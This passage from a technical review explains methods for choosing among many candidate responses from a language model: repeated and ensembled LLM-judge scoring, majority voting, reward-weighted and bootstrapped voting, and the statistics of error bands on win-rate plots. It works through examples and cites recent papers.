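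### Separating repetition from better instructions

Lail and Markham (2026) report the largest gains, in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with one right response and three wrong ones. The judge graded every response from 1 to 10 at temperature 1, and they counted it as correct only if the right response alone had the highest average score.

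| Judge | 1 judgment per response | 2 judgments | 3 judgments | 4 judgments | 8 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 71.4% |

Accuracy rises with the number of judgments roughly as the variance formula suggests. If accuracy rose in proportion to the fall in per-call variance, two judgments would bring 57% of the gain from eight, and four would bring 86%. GPT-5.4 achieved 57% and 79% of that gain.

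A separate change gave the judge one extra sentence of instructions suited to the type of task, such as telling it to check that every step of a mathematical argument is valid. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one judgment and by 2.1 points with eight. Using eight judgments instead of one raised accuracy by 9.8 points without the extra sentence and by 8.9 points with it. The two methods seem to work differently, since the extra sentence barely changed how much the grades varied between calls but left fewer ties between responses.

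The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points combines these two changes with a change of judge. The baseline is a single judgment from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the higher score comes from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight judgments and the extra sentence. Haiku reached 84.8% with eight judgments alone, and the sentence added only 1.0 of the 13.5 points. For Sonnet with eight judgments, the sentence raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on the 183 mathematics questions from 89.0% to 75.3%.

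The scoring rule probably exaggerates the benefit of repetition. It counts every tie as wrong, but a working system would pick one of the tied responses and sometimes be right. GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of examples with one judgment and 4.5% with eight. If every tie were between the right response and one wrong one, breaking ties at random would give 81.9% accuracy with one judgment and 83.8% with eight, and the gain would shrink from 9.8 points to about 2. Some ties must involve only wrong responses or more than two candidates, so the real gain is somewhere between the two.

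The results at different temperatures also suggest that ties matter. A single judgment was about equally accurate at every temperature, but the average of eight was 77.1% accurate at temperature 0 and 81.5% at temperature 1. Averaging can break ties only if the grades vary, so a developer who plans to average judgments should not make them as repeatable as possible.

Eight judgments cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the prompt once. Eight judgments from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate under the paper's rule. Lail and Markham turned off the models' extended reasoning. Extended reasoning might reduce the noise in each call, leaving less for averaging to remove.

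### Averaging different scorers

Different scorers can cancel some of each other's persistent errors, which repeated calls to one scorer can't do. Suppose m equally good scorers have persistent errors with a correlation of r between any two of them. The average of one judgment from each has

error variance = V_p × (r + (1 − r)/m) + V_c / m.

When r = 1, all the scorers make the same mistakes, and the formula reduces to the one for repeated calls to a single judge. In the running example, with r = 0.5 and N = 16, three different judges give a win rate of 87.8% if half the error is per-call noise and 86.5% if a tenth of it is. Both rates are higher than those from eight judgments by one judge, which were 87.2% and 84.1%. As m grows, the error variance approaches V_p × r, the part that all the scorers share.

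*CyclicJudge* (2026) derives a similar result for the average score on a benchmark. In its formula, more test questions and responses reduce random noise, but only using more of the available judges reduces judge bias. Using all of them brings the bias to zero, but that bias is defined relative to the judges' average, so a preference they all share would remain.

Coste et al. (2023), whose experiments with flipped labels are described above, trained an ensemble of reward models that differed only in their random starting points. They ranked candidates by the lowest score from any model, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, and reported that this almost eliminated the decline in quality at large N. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors without eliminating it, because all the members overrated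 some of the same bad responses. Models pretrained separately made better ensembles than models that differed only in their final stage of training, presumably because they shared fewer errors.

Recent judges also share many errors. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models to judge whether AI agents had completed computer and phone tasks, using 1,019 recorded attempts labelled by people. Rerunning the same judge at temperature 0.7 changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Replacing each verdict with the judge's most common one over many reruns could therefore change at most about 9% of them, and some of those changes would make correct verdicts wrong.

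A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. Each of the three was right about 90% of the time on the full set, so if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. But they often made the same mistake of accepting an unfinished task as complete. This mistake accounted for two-thirds of all errors across the 27 judges and was each judge's most common error. On 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

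Adding a weaker scorer can also fail to help. Lail and Markham mixed scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, relying more on the larger model when the smaller one's grades varied. The mixture reached 80.2% on examples not used to tune it, while eight judgments from GPT-5.4 alone reached 81.5% on the full set. With only about 340 examples and a margin of error of 4.2 points, this doesn't show that mixing is harmful, but it gives a developer little reason to pay for both models.

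### From judging accuracy to best-of-N quality

Few of these studies measure the quality of the response that best-of-N would return. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy on pairs, and Sun and colleagues measure pass-or-fail verdicts on single attempts. Lail and Markham come closest, because their judge chooses among four candidates. But they record only whether it picked the right one, not how much worse a wrong pick was.

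Accuracy on pairs can overstate how well a judge picks from a larger group. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges picked the verified answer less often when it was grouped with four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one. Some drop is inevitable, since each extra alternative is another chance for a bad response to get a high score.

Under the running example's assumptions, the noisy scorer ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Improving that to 79%, a gain as large as the one GPT-4o got from using the mean in the test above, would raise the scorer's win rate at N = 16 from 83.5% to 86.8%. But a gain on a public test may not carry over to a pool of candidates from one model, where most responses are more alike.

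Landesberg measured the quality of the selected response but scored each response only once, with GPT-5 at temperature 0. On 99% of his prompts, at least two of the four responses tied for the highest score, so the judge could usually rule out weak responses but not choose among the rest. Averaging repeated scores might break many of these ties, but that would help only if the averages reflected real differences in quality.

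None of these studies compares greedy with repeated scoring for best-of-N on Arena-Hard. Yorke used Arena-Hard prompts but did not test whether combining judgments helps. The comparison is simple to run with a pool of responses of known quality. A developer would collect one greedy judgment and eight sampled ones for each response. For each prompt, they would then compare the quality of the response with the highest greedy score to that of the response with the highest average sampled score.

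## Voting among candidate answers

In answer self-consistency, also called majority voting, the model solves the same problem N times, a program extracts the final answer from each solution, and the system returns the most common answer. The method doesn't use a reward model, so errors in reward scores can't affect it. But it works only if a program can tell when two answers match, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

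*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) quotes an early result on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Google's PaLM-540B model solved 56.5% of the problems with one solution per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40 solutions.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem ten times and a reward model scores each solution from 0 to 10.

| Final answer | Solutions | Scores | Average score |
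|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 6.0, 5.5, 5.0, 4.5, 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 3 | 8.0, 7.5, 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The vote returns 24, and best-of-N returns 18. If the problem needs a long calculation, slips usually lead to different wrong numbers, so five solutions are unlikely to reach 24 by accident. In that case 24 is probably right, and the solution ending in 18 may contain a slip that the reward model missed.

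Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. For example, a car that drives to a town at 30 mph and returns by the same road at 60 mph averages 40 mph, but 45 is a tempting answer. Even when most solutions make a mistake like this, best-of-N can succeed if the reward model gives its top score to one of the few correct solutions. Suppose that, on another problem, the most common answer is 24 and the highest-scoring solution gives 18. Neither method returns 12, but methods that combine votes and scores can.

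How well voting works depends on both how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time and votes over 15 solutions. If every wrong solution gives the same answer, at least eight of the 15 must be right, which happens only 5% of the time. If every wrong solution gives a different answer, two right ones are enough, and the vote succeeds 96% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steady improvement with N as a property of voting, but this holds only if the right answer is the most common one. When all the wrong solutions agree, accuracy falls from 30% with one solution to 16% with five and 5% with 15.

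Voting may need many solutions to pick the right answer when that answer is only slightly more likely than the most common wrong one. Let Δ be the difference between their probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that voting succeeds with probability 1 − δ given 2 log(1/δ) / Δ² solutions, while best-of-N needs only 2 log(1/δ) / Δ. For Δ = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, that is 600 solutions for voting and 60 for best-of-N. The best-of-N result assumes that only the right answer gets the highest reward, so it doesn't cover noisy scores.

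### How noise changes the comparison

In the appendix of *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha and colleagues compare the two methods on a true-or-false question. The model answers correctly with probability p. The reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus an exponentially distributed error with a mean and standard deviation of β. With unlimited candidates, best-of-N is right with probability

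e^(1/β) p / (1 − p + e^(1/β) p).

The vote is always right if p is above one half and always wrong if p is below one half. The table shows both for models that are right 30% and 60% of the time.

| Noise β | Best-of-N, p = 0.3 | Vote, p = 0.3 | Best-of-N, p = 0.6 | Vote, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 | 54% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 41% | 0% | 71% | 100% |
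| 5 | 34% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

As reward-model noise grows, the accuracy of best-of-N falls towards that of a single solution. Voting doesn't use the reward model, so noise doesn't affect it, but a better reward model can't correct the result when the most common answer is wrong.

The limits on best-of-N in the middle rows depend on the errors being exponential. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version that replaces e^(1/β) with c, the probability that a right solution exceeds a very high score divided by the probability that a wrong one does. For the error types discussed earlier, c is infinite when the errors are normal and of equal size, and 1 when they are heavy-tailed.

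### Weighting votes by reward

The simplest way to combine votes and scores is to add up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. In the example, the answer 24 wins with a total of 24.5, while 12 gets 22.5 and 18 gets 9. But the winner depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 2 from every score makes 12 the winner, and subtracting 7 makes 18 the winner. Training a typical reward model doesn't fix this starting point, so the choice between the three answers is partly arbitrary. If scores are negative, each extra solution lowers its answer's total. That could explain why Rakhsha and colleagues got accuracies of only 36–55% on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA when they summed the scores of a reward model called GRM, compared with 76–79% for plain voting.

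Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid this problem by standardising the scores for each prompt. They subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each solution i a value zᵢ. The weight of answer a is then

S(a) = Σ exp(zᵢ / τ) over solutions that reach a, divided by Σ exp(zᵢ / τ) over all solutions.

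The system returns the answer with the largest weight. As the temperature τ goes to infinity, every solution counts equally and the method becomes a plain vote. As τ goes to zero, the top-scoring solution gets all the weight and the method becomes best-of-N. In the example, the winner is 18 for τ below about 0.76, 24 for τ above about 2.9, and 12 in between.

Singh and Chowdhury tested the method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, using 24 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B. A single solution was right 63.6% of the time, and at least one of the 24 was right on 90.2% of problems.

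| Reward model | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Skywork V1 | 68.6% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| ArmoRM | 71.0% | 74.8% | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 | 76.8% | 74.8% | 78.8% |

Best-of-N varied by 14 points depending on the reward model, and with the worst one it did no better than a single solution. The reward-weighted vote varied by only six points. It scored four points higher than the plain vote with the best reward model but two points lower with the worst, where a higher τ would probably have helped.

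The paper says that reward-weighted voting beats every method that uses all 24 solutions, but with ArmoRM, the plain vote solved three more of the 500 problems. On the other three benchmarks (GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the code-reasoning test CruxEval), reward-weighted voting scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than whichever of best-of-N and the plain vote did better. The main advantage of reward-weighted voting is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance whether best-of-N or the plain vote will do better. Best-of-N beat the plain vote by 4.2 points on MMLU but lost to it by 5.8 on CruxEval.

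With 512 solutions per MATH500 problem and ArmoRM as the reward model, best-of-N reached 69.8% accuracy, the plain vote 77.4% and the reward-weighted vote 77.8%. At that sample size, nearly all of the improvement over best-of-N came from counting answers.

Agreement between solutions can also be used to decide when to stop sampling. After each new solution, Singh and Chowdhury's stopping rule tests whether the model would give one answer more than half the time. With a limit of 512 solutions, it stopped early on 65.2% of the MATH500 problems and was right on 94.5% of those. Across all problems, it used an average of 196 solutions and was right on 78.0%, so its accuracy was only about 47% on the problems where it didn't stop early. The rule controls the risk of stopping on an answer that lacks a majority, but it stops just as quickly on a wrong answer as on an equally common right one.

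### Majority of the Bests

Rakhsha and colleagues' method takes a vote among the winners of many small best-of-N contests, all drawn from one pool of scored solutions:

1. Draw m of the N solutions at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring solution drawn.
3. Repeat many times and return the answer that wins most often.

Reusing a pool to estimate how a result would vary is called bootstrapping. The solution ranked k-th from the bottom wins a contest with probability (k/N)^m − ((k−1)/N)^m, so the chances can be calculated without drawing any samples. In the example, with ten solutions and m = 3, the answer 12 has a 51% chance of winning, 18 has a 27% chance and 24 has a 21% chance, so the method returns 12. The calculation needs no extra model calls.

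The choice of m matters in much the same way as the temperature. With m = 1, the method is a plain vote. With m = N, the top-scoring solution appears in at least 63% of the contests and wins every one it appears in, so the method returns the best-of-N answer. Rakhsha and colleagues set m to √N or use an automatic rule that searches for a value around which the winning chances are stable.

The method helps when best-of-N is unreliable but still returns the right answer more often than any single wrong one. In the true-or-false model, it is always right if best-of-N is right more than half the time, and always wrong if best-of-N is right less often than that. At p = 0.3, it turns a 54% chance of success into certain success when β = 1, but a 41% chance into certain failure when β = 2. It also loses some of the benefit of a large pool, since each contest has only m candidates. This loss is greatest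 when the reward model is accurate but the language model rarely finds the right answer.

The experiments used three language models, two reward models and five benchmarks, with 128 solutions per question. The table shows the accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B with GRM, with m chosen automatically.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Summed scores | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
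| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Majority of the Bests beat the plain vote in all 30 combinations. The paper reports improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30, but two of those are exact ties. The largest gain was 11.4 points and the largest loss 0.9. With the newer Skywork V2 reward model, summing the scores beat Majority of the Bests in five of 15 combinations, by up to 3.5 points. A well-behaved score scale may therefore be enough to make summing, the simpler method, competitive.

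### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote only to filter answers. It discards every answer that makes up less than a fraction α of the solutions, then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. With α = 0.2, the method keeps 12 and 24 in the example and returns 12, which has the higher average score. With α = 0.05, it discards nothing and returns 18, and with α = 0.4, it keeps only 24.

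The filter limits the reward model's error on any surviving answer. Suppose ε is again 10 points on a 100-point scale. The reward model can be off by at most 20 points on an answer that makes up a quarter of the responses, because a larger error would push the average squared error above ε². It could be off by 100 points on an answer that makes up one response in 100.

Di and colleagues allow the system to submit k answers and judge it by the best of them. If exactly one answer is optimal and N is large enough, the regret is at most

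ε_opt + constant × √(C × ε² / k),

where ε_opt is the reward model's error on the right answer and C is 1 divided by that answer's probability. The bound has no term that grows with N, unlike the bound for plain best-of-N, and no method can have a better worst-case rate. By contrast, voting can have a large regret even with perfect scores and unlimited solutions. The proof sets α to three-quarters of the right answer's probability, which a developer would have to guess.

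The main experiments used Qwen3-4B with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained for mathematics. They used 500 solutions per problem on MATH-500 and the AIME 2024 competition, and 2,000 on GSM8K. The last column gives the range across five values of α when the system submits one answer.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.6% | 86.4% | 86.0–87.4% |
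| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 36.7% | 50.0–56.7% |
| GSM8K | 83.6% | 82.7% | 85.3–86.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the best result there beats best-of-N by one problem. The best-of-N baseline is also unusual because it gives each answer the average reward of all solutions that reach it. Averaging reduces the noise for common answers but not for rare ones, so ordinary best-of-N might score differently. None of the three papers tests its method against the other two, so the best combination is still unknown.

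### Prompts without a final answer

If a prompt asks for a business plan or a short story, as open-ended prompts like those in Arena-Hard might, all 16 responses will be worded differently, so each gets one vote. Reward-weighted voting then returns the highest-scoring response, as does Majority of the Bests for any m above 1. Best-of-Majority discards either all the responses or none.

Grouping similar responses would remove the ties but would not ensure that the most common kind of response is good. On a mathematics problem, solutions that reach the right answer count as equally good, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Good business plans, however, can differ as much as bad ones, and the most typical plan may be mediocre. If typicality were unrelated to quality, a response chosen for being typical would have an expected quality of only 60 in the running example, while the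 noisy scorer's choice averages 72.5. Choosing typical responses helps only if unusual ones tend to be worse, for instance because they misread the request.

Several methods replace exact matching with a looser measure of agreement. In Universal Self-Consistency, as *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes it, a language model reads the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. In that paper's own system, a model reads all the candidate findings, including minority ones, and uses them to write a new program. The system can then test the program on worked examples, which isn't possible with a business plan. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and uses the centre of those vectors to select an answer. The centre can give more weight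 to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability, which sometimes lets a high-probability minority answer win.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) also compares learned representations of responses. With 20 responses per question, its method was about as accurate as exact voting on GSM8K (89.1% against 89.6%) and less accurate on TriviaQA (70.6% against 73.1%). The method also worked on TruthfulQA, where exact voting could not produce a result, but its truthfulness score did not improve when the pool grew from five responses (0.445) to 20 (0.436). TruthfulQA questions concern popular misconceptions, so the most common answer may often be wrong.

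## How to read a win-rate plot with error bands

Researchers often use a plot to compare scoring methods for open-ended prompts. The horizontal axis shows N, the number of candidates, on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps to the right multiply N by the same factor. The vertical axis shows the win rate against a fixed baseline. Each scoring method has its own curve, with a shaded band showing how far chance might have moved it. What the band measures can differ greatly between plots, even when the bands look alike.

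These invented results could come from such a plot. They cover 500 prompts and include no ties.

| Scoring method | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment per response | 42% | 49% | 55% | 58% |
| Average of eight judgments | 42% | 52% | 60% | 64% |

At N = 1 there is only one response to choose from, so the scoring method has no effect and the curves should meet. If they don't, the evaluator used different responses or different verdicts for each curve. The gap at N = 1 is due to chance, and it gives a first idea of how much of the gap at larger N could also be chance.

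### What a band can represent

Suppose an evaluator runs the N = 16 experiment many times on the same 500 prompts, with new candidates, scores and verdicts each time. The method wins 60% of comparisons on average, but its chance of winning varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. A fifth of the variation between runs comes from the grading judge, whose verdict on the same response sometimes changes. The table gives the half-width of five bands the evaluator could draw around a single run's 60%.

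| What varies | What the band shows | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's verdicts | One standard deviation | 0.8 points |
| Candidates, scores and verdicts | One standard deviation | 1.7 points |
| Candidates, scores and verdicts | 95% interval | 3.4 points |
| Prompts as well | One standard error | 2.2 points |
| Prompts as well | 95% interval | 4.3 points |

The widest band is more than five times as wide as the narrowest. A reader can't tell which band the plot uses unless the caption states both what varies and what the band shows.

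Some plots instead show variation over training seeds, the random starting points from which researchers train several copies of a reward model. This band shows how reliably the training procedure produces a good scorer. It leaves out variation between prompts if researchers test every copy on the same prompts, and its width is often very uncertain. With three seeds and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

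### The standard error and the paired difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger set of possible prompts. The standard error then measures how much the average score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For n prompts with scores sᵢ and average s̄,

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

The 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. If every score is a win (1) or a loss (0) and the win rate is p, the standard error is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 60% win rate on 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points.

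Ties count as half a win and make the standard error slightly smaller. The earlier system with 260 wins, 40 ties and 200 losses has a standard error of 2.1 points, while the win-or-loss formula gives 2.2. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the win-or-loss formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make intervals too wide.

To compare two methods on the same prompts, an evaluator can subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt and apply the formula to the differences. Suppose the two methods in the plot had these results at N = 16.

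| | One judgment wins | One judgment loses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight judgments win | 240 prompts | 60 prompts |
| Eight judgments lose | 35 prompts | 165 prompts |

Eight judgments win on 300 prompts and one judgment wins on 275, a difference of 5 points. On 405 prompts the two methods have the same result, so the difference there is zero. If a is the share of prompts on which only the first method wins and b the share on which only the second wins, the variance of the differences is

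a + b − (a − b)².

Here the variance is 0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05², or 0.1875. Dividing it by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points.

An unpaired analysis uses only the two standard errors and ignores which prompts each method won. It gives √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points, and an interval from −1.1 to 11.1. The same 500 prompts therefore provide fairly good evidence of a difference in one analysis and weak evidence in the other. The general relation is

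SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂,

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores across prompts, 0.62 in this example. Pairing helps whenever r is positive, which is likely because some prompts are easier to win than others for both methods.

### Overlapping bands

In the plot, the 95% bands at N = 16 run from 55.7% to 64.3% for eight judgments and from 50.6% to 59.4% for one. They overlap by almost 4 points, although the paired interval for the difference in win rate excludes zero. Each band shows the uncertainty in one method's win rate, and the two methods share much of that uncertainty. A sample with unusually easy prompts would raise both curves and barely change the gap.

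Overlapping error bands are weak evidence that two methods are equal. Two 95% bands of equal width overlap until the gap between the win rates reaches 3.9 standard errors. But the gap is already significant at the 5% level at 2.8 standard errors if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated, at 2.0 if their correlation is 0.5, and at 1.2 if it is 0.8.

Miller illustrates this with two fictional models tested on 5,000 mathematics questions. They score 65.5% and 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, and their 95% intervals overlap slightly. The paired interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero. On a 164-question programming test, the second model leads by a larger margin, 3.1 points, but the paired interval includes zero.

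Separation is stronger evidence if the bands are 95% intervals that include variation between prompts. The gap between the two estimates is then more than 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. The standard error of the difference can't be larger than that sum, so the gap is also more than 1.96 times its own standard error. But bands of one standard error can separate when the gap is only 1.4 times its own standard error, and a gap at least that large occurs by chance about 16% of the time when there is no true difference.

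### Variation between runs and between prompts

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a score into two parts. Prediction noise is the variation on a fixed prompt when the system answers it again. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, because a system's expected score differs from one prompt to another:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

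In the example with repeated runs, the total of 0.24 consists of 0.09 from the prompts and 0.15 from the runs. A best-of-N run includes sampling and scoring the candidates, so prediction noise covers both.

Bands based only on reruns leave out data noise. In one of Wang's examples, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Bands from reruns would have zero width and not overlap. But a different set of 100 questions would typically shift each score by about 5 points, so B's lead may not hold. An evaluator can ignore data noise only if the tested prompts are the only ones that matter, as with a company's fixed list of customer questions.

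Making a model's answers less random can also narrow a rerun band without making the comparison more reliable. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prediction noise then accounts for two-thirds of the variance. If the model always gives its most probable answer, prediction noise disappears but data variance triples, so the total stays the same. Wang found a similar pattern on CruxEval, where prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

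Averaging several runs reduces the total variance. With five runs in the example, prediction variance falls from 0.15 to 0.03 and the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.5. The evaluator has to average the runs for each prompt before computing the standard error. Treating the 2,500 results as independent would give 1.0 point, which is too small because answers to the same prompt are correlated. Miller reports the same problem with questions that share a reading passage. On the DROP reading test, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

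Five runs per prompt also let the evaluator estimate prediction variance and prompt variance separately. The variance between runs of the same prompt, averaged over all prompts, estimates prediction variance and is 0.15 here. The variance of the five-run averages across prompts is 0.12. Prediction noise accounts for 0.03 of that (0.15 / 5), which leaves 0.09 for the prompts. When Wang omitted a similar correction for differences between models on MATH500, the typical error in the variance estimates reached 70%.

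Pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes prediction noise, so they work best together. Wang gives approximate figures for two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
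| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Without rounding the standard error, the first threshold is 10.8 points. A difference must exceed the threshold in the last column for a test to find it reliably.

In a training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, version B scored higher than version A throughout the original plot. An unpaired analysis that resampled the tasks found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. Prediction noise in the difference was about six times as large as data noise, so in this case an error band computed from reruns would have included most of the uncertainty.

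Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, but all the data came from tests with right and wrong answers. No one has tested whether the same is true of win rates on open-ended prompts.

### Plotting the difference

The band around a win-rate curve helps show whether a method beats the baseline. If the whole 95% interval is above 50%, the method probably does. Comparing one curve with another requires a different band.

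Wang warns against using comparisons with a fixed baseline to put error bars on a leaderboard. Two similar systems may both differ greatly from the baseline, in which case each has a wide band even though the difference between them is known precisely. Such cases were rare in the data. The standard error of the difference between two models was usually close to that of a single model's score, so a reader who has only the published accuracies can use the single-model standard error as a rough guide.

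That guide is probably too cautious for two scoring methods that choose from the same candidates, because they often return the same response. If they agree on 80% of 500 prompts, their results can differ on only 100, and the standard error of the difference is at most √(0.2/500), or 2.0 points. At 95% agreement, the maximum is 1.0 point. Two of the few exceptions to Wang's rule came from a similar situation, in which a coding system applied a fixed filter instead of generating new predictions.

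These limits apply only if the judge grades each distinct response once and the evaluator reuses the verdict. If the judge grades the same response separately for each method, it may give different verdicts and create a difference between the methods that has nothing to do with scoring.

A more informative plot would therefore show the difference between the methods at each N, with its own 95% band and a line at zero. At N = 16 in the example, it would show a difference of 5 points with a band from 1.2 to 8.8. An evaluator can draw this plot from the same results as the original, but a reader would need the results for each prompt to reconstruct it.

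### Points that share candidates

The points on a best-of-N curve are rarely separate experiments, because evaluators can estimate them all from one pool by weighting each response by its chance of winning. For a pool of K responses, Gui and colleagues give the weight of the one ranked j-th from the bottom as

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table shows how the weights change with N for K = 64. Its last row gives the number of responses per prompt whose plain average would be about as noisy, assuming that results are equally variable at every rank.

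| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the top-scoring response | 1.6% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Equivalent number of responses | 64 | 27 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

With a pool of 64 responses per prompt, the estimate at N = 64 uses only the top-scoring response to each prompt, so it is no more precise than a single run of best-of-64. A larger pool would help. With 256 responses, the estimate at N = 64 would be based on about seven responses per prompt. But a judge must compare every response in the pool with the baseline, which already takes 32,000 verdicts for 64 responses to each of 500 prompts.

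A design that needs less grading takes the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt and grades only the one the reward model ranks highest in each set. This gives one selected response per prompt at each N. Neighbouring points on the plot still share some of these responses, because the highest-ranked of the first 32 is also the highest-ranked of the first 16 half the time.

Points on the curve that are estimated from the same candidates have correlated errors. Under the same assumption as in the table, the prediction noise at N = 16 and at N = 32 has a correlation of about 0.9 when both estimates use the full pool. If chance raises the curve at 16, it will probably raise it at 32 as well. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence of precision, and a method's lead at five neighbouring values of N is not five independent pieces of evidence that it is better.

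### Looking for a peak or a gap

An ordinary 95% band is designed for one value of N chosen in advance, but readers usually scan the whole plot for the largest gap between two curves or the point where one starts to fall. With six independent comparisons, at N = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, at least one would look significant by chance about 26% of the time. A standard correction for six comparisons widens the band from ±1.96 to ±2.64 standard errors, which is stricter than necessary when the points are correlated.

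A simultaneous band accounts for the correlation. For their real candidate pools, Gui and colleagues resampled the prompts 2,000 times, keeping all the candidates for a prompt together. In general, this method finds the largest deviation on each resampled curve, measured in standard errors, and uses the 95th percentile of these deviations as the multiplier. The resulting band covers all the tested values of N at once with 95% confidence.

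The choice of band can decide whether a decline looks real. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored mathematics answers paired with the wrong questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 8 and was 2.3 points lower at N = 256. The simultaneous interval for this drop ran from −0.3 to 4.8 points, so it included zero. An ordinary 95% interval would have excluded zero if the simultaneous multiplier was above 2.2, which is plausible with so many values of N.

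Extra curves also add comparisons. Five scoring methods form ten pairs, so six values of N give 60 comparisons. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After a correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which would have had a p-value of about 0.03 if it had been the only planned comparison. The analysis was unpaired because results for individual questions were not public, so a paired analysis might have detected more real differences.

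Neither kind of band supports claims about values of N larger than the pool, where the curve could still turn down. A win rate that rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis can't do so indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100% (or N/(N + 1) against a fresh response from the same model).

### Errors that more prompts do not reduce

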